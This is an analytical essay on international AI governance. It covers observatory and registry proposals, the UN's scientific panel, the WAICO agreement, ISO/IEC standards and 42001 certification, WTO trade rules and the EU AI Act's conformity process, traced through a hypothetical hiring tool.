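Wallach and colleagues point out that some states can't review AI applications thoroughly before adopting them. In the part of the plan closest to a rating, an international body could tell these states which tools have been through testing, compliance review and certification, and what difficulties and trade-offs other countries faced when using them.

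In the framework, the observatory would keep four registries. The information would come from the one that records each system's tests, verification and updates, and the experience of states that have deployed it. The other three would cover harmful incidents, new and expected applications, and the origins of data, code and models.

If Mozambique's employment service were considering buying the Canadian hiring tool, the registry might show that a laboratory in São Paulo tested the February version on applications in Portuguese, and that the vendor has updated the tool twice since. It might also show that Brazil's employment service kept the tool only after assigning more staff to check its rejections. That last entry is probably the most valuable, because it shows what the tool costs to run properly, which a certificate wouldn't.

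But the registry wouldn't give a grade. Officials in Mozambique would have to work out whether the Brazilian results apply to their own applicants, which takes expertise they are short of. A state with no testing staff would get more use from a plain verdict than from a file of evidence. Someone has to choose the pass mark for a verdict, though, and the framework leaves that to whichever standards the entry refers to.

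Those standards could be hard to look up. Wallach and colleagues complain that most AI certification programmes of the time didn't publish their guidelines. A buyer learns very little from an entry that records only "certified" under such a programme.

The registry would also depend on people reporting things that embarrass them. A vendor has little to gain from publishing a failed test, and a ministry that wasted public money on a bad tool may be just as reluctant to report it. Wallach and colleagues suggest standardised reports and confidential channels for whistleblowers. These would probably bring out some serious incidents, but they seem less likely to produce a steady supply of useful, routine reports about mediocre tools.

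*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues) describes the observatory in more detail. It would keep an incident database and a registry of AI systems, gather data on investment and uses, run working groups on subjects such as education and labour markets, draft model laws and publish an annual report. The registry would concentrate on the applications with the largest social and economic effects, measured by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with the application and the stakes involved.

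By that measure, a companion chatbot with ten million users would enter the registry early, since people talk to it for hours. A hiring tool from a small Canadian company might never be added, although Mozambique would need that information more, because fewer others examine a less famous product. A registry for watching the most consequential systems would therefore list quite different products from one for helping small buyers, and an observatory with a limited budget might have to choose between them.

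Mulgan and colleagues model their proposed observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, though it would have to work much faster. Member organisations would nominate the experts, scientists would do most of the work, and governments would decide what to do about the findings. Mulgan and colleagues hope a focus on facts rather than prescription would give the observatory legitimacy. That is plausible for figures on investment, but less so for entries on individual products, because a company that loses a contract over a bad entry will dispute the facts. The proposal doesn't name a funder.

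### The UN and the standards exchange

The UN moved faster on the scientific part of this plan than on standards. Its advisory body on AI, set up in October 2023, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report recommended an AI standards exchange that would bring together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and members of a new scientific panel. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. It would also debate and evaluate the standards and look for gaps in them.

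The exchange would therefore have judged standards and left products to others. Mozambique could have learned from such a register that three methods exist for measuring bias in a hiring tool, and perhaps that experts think one of them is poor, but not how any particular tool had scored. The advisory body also considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one at that stage.

Governments adopted less than this. The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly approved on 22 September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future, provided for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It called on existing standards bodies to work together on interoperable standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights, but created no new institution for this purpose.

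The UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) set out the roles of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, and the dialogue held its first session in July 2026. In its first output, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the panel assesses AI's capabilities, risks and effects, and aims to avoid undue optimism or pessimism. This is close to the annual report that Mulgan and colleagues wanted. Under the terms of reference, the panel's findings should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so the panel could not approve or reject a product.

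The ITU, ISO and IEC took up the standards work themselves and in 2025 opened an AI Standards Exchange Database, a searchable catalogue of standards and related technical publications. It can help regulators find out what exists and save small vendors from searching several websites. But it only lists documents, so a buyer can't use it to find out which hiring tools follow a published method or how well they do.

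The three organisations also held a summit in Seoul in December 2025, where they issued a joint statement. According to the ITU, it contains four commitments:

- to build social as well as technical considerations into standards
- to understand better how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies standards
- to work with companies on building countries' AI skills

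All four are about how people write, understand and use standards, and none commits anyone to test an application. But the second and third respond to a real complaint, which Wallach and colleagues also make, that industry and governments dominate standards work while civil society has little part in it.

### What the WAICO agreement provides

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, which brought the total to 37.

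*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives a clearer idea of what WAICO could do by going through the agreement article by article.

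WAICO has two organs. A Council of the member states makes the decisions and elects its own chair, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups and admit observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on applications. The agreement sets no entry conditions, so a state with no AI regulator can become a member. The proposed International AI Organization, by contrast, would require a state to prove its competence before joining.

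The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a decision takes two-thirds of the members present and voting. The number of votes this requires depends heavily on attendance:

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
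| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |

Magliveras gives 13 as the minimum for 29 members, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the minimum is 14. The first row matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so WAICO could start work with three members while the other signatories were still deciding. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision, which is possible if one of the two states present abstains and abstentions don't count as votes. This becomes much less likely once more states ratify.

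WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into ten contribution classes plus one for the least developed. Members' level of development and ability to pay may also count. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects and accept contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these outside contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's aims.

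That last condition would matter a good deal if WAICO ever assessed products, because a vendor could then give money to the body that judges its tools. The agreement relies on the Council to notice any undue influence. Gifts from companies are less of a worry for an organisation that mostly runs training courses.

Under the agreement, one of WAICO's functions is to align and coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The same clause covers policy consensus, interoperability (making systems work together) and the sharing of good practice. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional body for communications ministries, describes this function as harmonising technical standards, which sounds firmer than aligning and coordinating them. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial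 Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) classifies the treaty under "design and testing standards", but none of the functions Magliveras lists is to test, certify or rate anything. WAICO also has no stated power to make members adopt the standards it coordinates, and it deals only with civilian AI.

WAICO is also to run a platform that matches supply and demand for AI among its members, which could matter more for applications. Mozambique's employment service, for example, could presumably use it to look for a hiring tool. If the Council required suppliers to publish test results before being listed, WAICO would have a modest quality scheme that suppliers had a commercial incentive to follow. Without that requirement, the platform would do little more than introduce buyers to suppliers.

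Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, published a proposal for a much stronger organisation with the same name. It would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, with experts and civil society taking part. The states that signed in Shanghai chose a looser organisation, which is probably one reason so many signed.

### Who has a seat

Supporters of WAICO say that the countries most affected by AI decisions have had little part in making them. In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies should not govern the technology. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev,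 said WAICO could become a leading international institution.

This argument has considerable merit, because the G7 and the OECD, which have done much of the international work on AI principles, consist mostly of rich countries. WAICO also comes with practical help. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), China plans about 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Training officials to test a hiring tool would help Mozambique more than another set of principles would, but it is unclear whether the courses teach this.

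By early August 2026, SESEC listed 16 signatories in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The United States, Japan, Britain and all EU members were absent. India, Nigeria and Mexico were also absent, so WAICO does not fully represent the Global South either. Of the three countries where the Canadian company sells its hiring tool, only Brazil had signed. Harmonised WAICO standards would therefore not help the company in Canada or South Korea unless those countries accepted them separately.

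Magliveras thinks some Western states will never be interested, partly because they already have their own rules, such as the EU's AI Act. He also thinks WAICO's promoters care more about Asia and Africa. If that is right, the absence of Western states isn't exactly a failure from China's point of view, but it makes a worldwide standard less likely.

The sharper criticism concerns China's leadership. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, a contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), sees WAICO as part of a strategy of building parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He expects WAICO to make state control of information look normal and its members to promote the same approach in more influential forums. SESEC expresses a milder doubt, leaving open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead its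 members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

The voting rule offers some protection because, as Magliveras describes it, China's vote counts the same as any other member's. China's influence would come from hosting the headquarters, offering the training and having by far the strongest AI industry among the members. A country that depends on Chinese models and courses may not often vote against China's draft of a standard, although Brazil or Indonesia might.

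Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. From the evidence so far, she thinks it combines activities that China already runs with individual countries. She expects standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. This fits Chatham House's report that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can modify, nearly a billion times. When a developer in Nairobi builds a hiring tool on Qwen, the model's built-in behaviour shapes the product whether or not Kenya has agreed to any Chinese standard.

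Blablová adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to push into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing of these models, people well beyond its membership would benefit. The agreement contains too little about testing for anyone to count on this, but WAICO's working groups could take up the issue.

WAICO also overlaps with the UN. Under its agreement, WAICO is to support AI governance within the UN framework, and Guterres attended the signing. Yet both bodies now hold regular meetings of governments on AI, promise to help poorer countries, and have an interest in common standards. A small foreign ministry with one official for digital policy can't follow all these meetings properly. Magliveras leaves open whether WAICO will influence UN discussions, but he asks how the UN could keep WAICO out of the dialogue if WAICO managed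 to produce binding rules. He sees the UN's slowness as one reason new bodies are stepping in.

### Does soft law lead to treaties or replace them?

Wallach and colleagues at the Carnegie Council don't think voluntary measures are enough and would prefer a treaty. In the Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), a submission to the UN's technology envoy, Kaspersen calls binding global rules the ultimate objective. They argue for starting with soft law because treaties are slow, the harms are already happening, and states can use soft law to try out commitments before making them binding.

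They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that soft law can lead to binding law. The declaration bound nobody when the General Assembly adopted it in 1948, but governments later turned much of it into two treaties, which they finished in 1966 and brought into force in 1976. The example supports the claim, but 28 years may be too slow for anyone who wants binding rules soon.

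In AI, a binding treaty followed non-binding principles more quickly. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Magliveras writes that no one has ratified the convention, but the Council of Europe (2026) reports that the EU did so on 15 May 2026. Five years from principles to a treaty text is fast by diplomatic standards. However, the drafters were mostly working among states with similar legal traditions, while the members of WAICO and the UN have more varied ones.

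The objection is that soft law can take a treaty's place. Once governments have a declaration, a panel and an annual summit, they can tell voters they have acted, and companies can point to voluntary codes when someone proposes a binding rule. Wallach and colleagues themselves list "alternatives to treaties" among the uses of soft law and acknowledge that some states dismiss it as weak. Magliveras thinks the UN's present initiatives can't lead to binding AI rules and sees no discussion of a treaty there.

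Forests are an example for those who object that voluntary measures can displace binding treaties. Governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio summit in 1992 and adopted non-binding principles instead. More than thirty years later, there is still no global forest treaty. It's hard to know whether the principles took away the pressure for a treaty or whether the same disagreements would have blocked one anyway. The example supports the objection only if the principles took away that pressure.

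For AI applications, the second case seems closer to the truth. No large group of states is close to agreeing on binding global rules for hiring tools, so an observatory or a standards catalogue does little to delay such rules. The objection is stronger for the most powerful models, where some governments might accept binding limits and frequent summits could give those governments a reason to postpone them.

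A body without sanctions also depends on who wants its information. A ministry about to spend its own budget has good reason to read a registry entry without being forced to. A private employer has less reason to look up how often a tool wrongly rejects people, since the harm falls mostly on the rejected applicants. To protect them, a national government would have to write the registry or the standard into its own law, which it could do without waiting for a treaty. It could, for example, bar employers from using tools with no published test results.

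## Consensus standards and certified companies: ISO and IEC

A government that wanted to write a standard for hiring tools into law would probably look first to ISO and the IEC. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as the Standards Council of Canada. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, first met in April 2018. It had six published standards in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page, and 45 by April 2026, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

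The best known ISO and IEC standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems. Companies can get certified to it, and some of the largest in the industry now advertise their certificates.

### From proposal to publication

Fort points out that ISO and IEC react to proposals from their members, so SC 42 doesn't pick its own subjects. It would write a standard for hiring tools only if a member asked for one. Suppose the Canadian body asks for a common method of measuring these tools' error rates.

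Each country has one vote and decides how far to get involved. Participating members have to vote on every ballot and contribute to meetings. Observers receive the documents and can comment. Even a country that is neither can vote on the last two drafts. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages in their Directives, the first rulebook to cover the technical work of both organisations:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
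|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and experts from at least five of them (four in small committees) |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Agreement within the group |
| Committee | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks and the group revises | Consensus among participating members, in the chair's judgement |
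| Enquiry | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote for six weeks on the final text | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | Staff correct remaining errors | Up to six weeks |

At their default lengths, the four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and responding to comments, since the committee has to answer every one. The chair can shorten the process by skipping the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes its enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. ISO and IEC cancel any project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, so a contested standard can easily take three or four years.

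### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. If an important group keeps objecting, the committee's leaders must hear the objection and try in good faith to resolve it, but under the ISO/IEC Directives, sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". The leaders can record the objection and carry on, and the objectors can appeal.

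This procedure works well enough for arguments about how to calculate an error rate, but less well for arguments about values, because a vote against a draft counts only if technical comments come with it. Suppose the Canadian draft required vendors to report error rates separately for gay and straight applicants. A country that outlaws homosexuality would have to give a technical reason for voting no, for instance that employers there can't lawfully collect the data, and its real objection might never appear in the record.

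ISO had a dispute of this kind over ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. Some delegations objected to listing sexual orientation among the grounds on which organisations shouldn't discriminate, and the final text mentions "personal relationships" instead. A Dutch company and a Saudi one can both follow that wording while doing quite different things.

The draft also came close to failing. In the enquiry vote of February 2010, 86 of the 105 eligible countries took part. Sixty voted yes, 18 voted no and the rest abstained. Abstentions don't count, so 23.1 per cent of the votes were negative, just under the 25 per cent limit. If two of the sixty had voted no instead, the figure would have been 25.6 per cent and the draft would have failed.

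A country that loses a vote doesn't have to use the result. National bodies may republish an international standard unchanged as their own, as China did with ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024. They may also publish a modified version or ignore it. This probably makes agreement easier, since a losing country gives up little. But the Canadian vendor could then find that Brazil and South Korea had adopted the common method for hiring tools with different changes.

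### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a company

SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ChatGPT came out two years into the project, and the standard was published in December 2023, slightly more than four years after the advisory group was set up.

To get a certificate, the hiring-tool company would first decide which of its activities the management system covers. It would write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks, and assess how the tool could affect applicants and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The company would state which controls it uses, which it leaves out, and why. It would then have to monitor the system's results, audit itself, have managers review the audit findings,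 and fix problems. KPMG (2025) notes that the standard doesn't replace laws, so the company would still have to meet any legal duties.

The certifier audits the company in two stages. Auditors first review documents to see whether the company is ready, then interview staff and sample records to check what it does in practice. AI CERTs, an AI certification vendor, describes the usual cycle as a three-year certificate with a surveillance audit every year. Renewal requires a fuller audit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it got its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The 2024 announcement named four services, including one that turns speech into text, so a buyer of any other Amazon product would have to check whether the certificate applied.

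An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how well its product performs, and the company largely sets its own limits. Suppose the hiring-tool company's policy allows the rejection rates for qualified men and qualified women to differ by up to ten percentage points and requires quarterly checks. If staff skip the spring check, the auditor should report a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet the requirements. If they do every check and find a gap of nine points each time, the auditor may have nothing to report. A good auditor might ask why the company chose ten points, and the company would need an answer, but the standard contains no number to compare it with.

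Publicity about certificates tends to blur the difference between auditing how a company manages AI and testing its products. In July 2026, Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that Dynascale, a local company that makes AI and workforce management software, had passed its audit with no nonconformities. Its founders said that clients now had independent verification that the systems behind their AI "are governed to the highest international benchmarks". The word "governed" is accurate, but a hotel manager who buys the company's staffing software could easily take the sentence to mean that someone had tested it. The article mentions no product test.

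The PIP breast implant scandal shows what an audit of management can miss. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the French manufacturer's quality system for years, while PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. Deliberate fraud is an extreme case, and a laboratory that tested only samples chosen by PIP might have missed it too. But buying implants on the open market and opening them would have been much more likely to expose it than reading PIP's records.

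### Who checks the certifier

All certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It bars them from certifying a system they helped design and from letting the people who audited a system decide whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. Accreditation bodies can also assess certifiers against it.

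That was 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself and eight months after Amazon's certificate. In the meantime, accreditors presumably had to judge certifiers by the general standard, plus any criteria they added themselves. Early certificates may therefore vary more in quality than later ones.

National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers that issue certificates. BSI, a British certifier, already had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the Dutch body. In November 2025 it became the first certifier to receive that accreditation from the British body, UKAS, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). Other countries' accreditors in turn evaluate UKAS, using a different standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

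Until the end of 2025, two international bodies organised these evaluations. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) dealt with certifiers and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) with laboratories. In October 2019 they decided to merge. Their successor, Global ACI, started work more than six years later with 156 accreditation bodies among its first members, according to ENAC, the Spanish accreditor. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) states that old accreditations remain valid and that six regional groups still support the evaluations.

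At each step, the party being examined pays its examiner. The hiring-tool company chooses and pays its certifier, the certifier pays its accreditor, and accreditors pay dues to Global ACI. These payments tempt certifiers to be lenient, but accreditation limits the temptation because a careless certifier can lose its accreditation. How well this works depends on how often accreditors observe audits and whether they are willing to suspend a certifier that pays them.

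AI certificates are still rare next to the older kinds. GlobalSTD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) uses data from the ISO Survey, the annual count of certificates:

| Standard | Subject | Valid certificates, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | quality | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 | environment | 676,232 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | information security | 96,709 |

The ISO Survey doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001, and a reliable world total of certificates for the standard is hard to find. The survey for 2025 covers only certificates from accredited certifiers, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), so it leaves out unaccredited ones, which anyone can sell. AI CERTs names Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security company Darktrace as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, along with dozens of smaller vendors. By comparison, a fifth of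 enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body EVS.

### Does certification change what companies do?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, so the best evidence comes from studies of related, older standards. All of these studies are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to get certified. If certified factories pollute less, they may have been cleaner before certification.

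In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities subject to clean-air law, some of which had ISO 14001 certificates. To account for self-selection, they modelled each facility's decision to join along with its later record, and found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. A companion paper from the same year, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others, after allowing for past emissions and violations.

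This is encouraging, because ISO 14001 doesn't set any emission limits either. Potoski and Prakash think it works through reputation, because outsiders value the certificate and companies therefore work to earn and keep it. But all these facilities were in a country with strict air-pollution law, official inspectors and public emissions data. The certificate may have helped companies meet limits that somebody else had set and was measuring. Few countries have comparable limits for a hiring tool's error rate, and hardly anyone outside the vendor measures it.

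In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that hadn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell only slightly, and total injury costs didn't fall. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certification, but it seems plausible that certification improves what customers and managers already care about more than it reduces harm to other people. Applicants rejected by an AI system are in a worse position than injured workers, who at least have a claim against the company.

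For AI, then, certification might well improve record-keeping and reduce careless mistakes. It seems much less likely to make a vendor narrow a gap in error rates that no customer has complained about.

### How trade law gives voluntary standards force

ISO can't make a government use its standards, but the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base binding technical regulations on the relevant international standard if there is one. The exception is when that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's aim. If a regulation follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim such as safety, the WTO presumes that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

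Peru used the rule against the European Union in a dispute about sardines. An EU regulation allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as sardines. A voluntary international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body held that Peru had to prove the standard was effective and appropriate for the EU's aims. It found that Peru had done so, which meant that a voluntary standard had in effect overridden a binding law.

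A great deal therefore depends on which standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for this:

- Transparency: outsiders can see what a body is working on and have time to comment.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process doesn't favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
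- Effectiveness and relevance: standards respond to real regulatory and market needs, and to scientific developments.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development dimension: developing countries can take part in practice and not only on paper.

The ISO/IEC Directives open with this list and present the whole procedure as a way to safeguard the principles. The principles have also affected a legal ruling. When Mexico challenged the American "dolphin-safe" label for tuna, it relied on a definition from a regional agreement on dolphin protection. The Appellate Body decided in 2012 that the definition wasn't an international standard, since new countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

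Under the tuna ruling, if a few like-minded governments founded the proposed International AI Organization and wrote its standards among themselves, those standards might not qualify as international standards. Members that based import rules on them would then lose a useful defence. It is harder to say whether the World AI Cooperation Organization's standards would qualify, because any state may apply to join but existing members decide whether to admit it. SC 42's standards are much more likely to qualify, because every national body has a right to take part and the WTO itself has observer-like status on the committee.

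Weak enforcement limits trade law here, as does the agreement's exclusion of services. The Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government can often stall an unwelcome ruling by appealing. Even so, most governments prefer to avoid disputes, and copying an ISO standard is an easy way to do that. Large customers may matter as much as trade law. AI CERTs reports that cloud customers now ask for proof of compliance before taking on a vendor, which would make ISO/IEC 42001 close to compulsory for a small company that wants their business.

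### Speed, industry influence and price

The most common complaint is that ISO and IEC are slow. Fort considers this especially serious in AI because the technology changes quickly. Under the current Directives, a first edition can also go up to five years without review, and the committee can then confirm it for up to twelve more.

The committee can act faster by starting a revision at any time or by issuing a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary document for urgent needs that requires only an eight-week ballot and a simple majority. A management standard also ages slowly because it contains so little that could go out of date. A duty to assess risks before release, for example, makes as much sense for an AI agent in 2026 as it did for the simpler systems of 2019. A standard with pass marks for hiring tools would protect applicants better but would need revising far more often,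 so slowness is a bigger obstacle to the kind of standard that buyers and applicants most need.

Critics also say that industry dominates. Experts do most of the drafting, and their employers usually pay for their time and travel, which favours large companies. An extreme case arose in 2007, when ISO and IEC's parent committee for information technology considered Microsoft's format for office documents as draft standard ISO/IEC 29500. In the first vote, 53 per cent of participating members were in favour and 26 per cent of all votes were against, so the draft failed on both thresholds. After a meeting on the comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest gives the new result as 75 per cent in favour and 14 per cent against, enough to pass. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, without success. Microsoft's opponents accused it of packing national committees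 with its business partners, though its rivals also lobbied hard.

A standard written without engineers from industry would probably be unusable, so the aim can't be to keep companies out. If the careful companies stay away, the others will write the text. In 2019 Cihon complained that the leading AI research organisations that worried about risk were "conspicuously absent" from standards work, and he urged them to join.

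Price is a smaller but more avoidable problem. ISO and IEC earn royalties from selling standards, and most of the texts are behind a paywall. A rejected applicant who wants to know what a vendor's certificate requires would have to buy the standard. ISO and IEC could answer that this income keeps them from depending on a few large donors. Exceptions are possible, though, and in April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free.

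### Who takes part

Participation is formally open and equal, but the people who do the work come from a fairly small group of countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 17 leadership posts in SC 42 and its working groups in November 2024. People from rich countries held 15 of them, and people from China and South Africa held one each. The editors who manage individual texts came from a similar group. When the committee reappointed editors for 11 documents in October 2020, nine of the posts went to people from Britain, Germany, France and Japan, and one each to people from China and India.

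The rules make it hard for poorer countries to catch up. A participating member that fails to vote gets a reminder and becomes an observer unless it gives a satisfactory answer within four weeks. A national body with one person responsible for all of information technology would struggle to cast an informed vote on every AI draft. And since a project needs experts from only five countries to begin, a small group can write most of a text before anyone else has studied it. Poorer countries can still vote on the finished draft, but changing it at that stage is much harder than helping to write it.

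ISO has tried to make it easier to take part. An older ISO supplement provided for "twinning", in which an experienced national body partners with a less experienced one. The current Directives call for remote participation in meetings where possible. Both measures make attendance cheaper, but neither pays for the weeks an expert needs to read and draft.

Civil society has a weak role in SC 42. In June 2026 ISO listed 29 outside organisations with formal links to the committee, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Many of the others were industry associations, and several were intergovernmental bodies. These organisations can't vote, but their comments get the same treatment as those of countries, and 26 of them, including the consumer and trade union groups, can propose new standards. Consumers International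 could therefore propose a standard for hiring tools, but it would need to persuade enough countries to supply the experts.

### China, the United States and the votes of everyone else

Cihon warned in 2019 that AI standards might become as contentious as those in telecommunications. The United States and China both hold important posts in SC 42. The American standards body runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, also an American, is chair until the end of 2027. Chinese experts have led the working group on computational methods. The Directives require people in these roles to set aside their national position. This rule is hard to enforce, but a chair who openly favoured one side would soon have trouble reaching consensus.

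The committee has coped better than might be expected. Fort contrasts it with the ITU, where some major American companies withdrew over proposals that critics described as low-quality or politically motivated. Fort also cites research that found real technical cooperation at ISO and IEC. The voting rules help, because neither China nor the United States can pass or block a draft alone. European countries are in a stronger position if they agree, because 16 votes against are enough to stop a draft in a ballot with 60 votes, and the European Union has 27 members.

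Cooperation is also easier because SC 42 has mostly worked on standards that don't require governments to agree on contested values. China and the United States can both accept a standard that tells companies to assess harms to society, since each government can still decide what counts as a harm. A standard that set a pass mark for political bias in chatbots would be much harder for the committee to agree on, and a draft might not get past the proposal stage.

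## Standards with legal force: the European AI Act

The European Union has asked a standards committee to set requirements on bias and human oversight that help determine whether a product may be sold. SC 42 mostly avoided such requirements. The request supports the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts detailed duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone.

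The AI Act's requirements for high-risk applications are broad. A provider, meaning the company that puts an AI application on the market, has to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, examine its data for possible bias and make sure people can oversee the application effectively. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these duties. The European Commission explained why in a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Since 1985, European legislators have written only the "essential requirements" for many products and left the technical details to standards.

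### From the Commission's request to the CE mark

Suppose the Canadian company wants to sell its hiring tool to employers in Germany. Software that filters or evaluates job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts listed tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and scoring applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. From there the process goes as follows:

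1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations of national standards bodies, for standards that cover the Act's requirements.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes drafts, and the national bodies collect public comments and vote.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
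4. Applications that follow the cited standard now have a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that they meet the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that they don't.
5. The provider completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration, registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE mark.
6. National market surveillance authorities can later demand documents, order corrections, take the tool off the market and impose fines.

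The company may legally ignore the standard, but it would then have to devise its own test for bias, justify it, and hope that a German regulator agreed. For a small vendor, following the standard will nearly always be cheaper and safer, so in practice it becomes the route to the market even though it is voluntary.

The hiring tool doesn't need an outside certifier. Some other high-risk applications need a notified body, which is a certifier that a member state has designated for the purpose:

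| Application | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The provider |
| Tool that identifies faces in a crowd, fully following cited standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| The same tool where no cited standards or common specifications exist | A notified body |
| Software that reads X-rays, if medical-device law requires outside assessment | A notified body |

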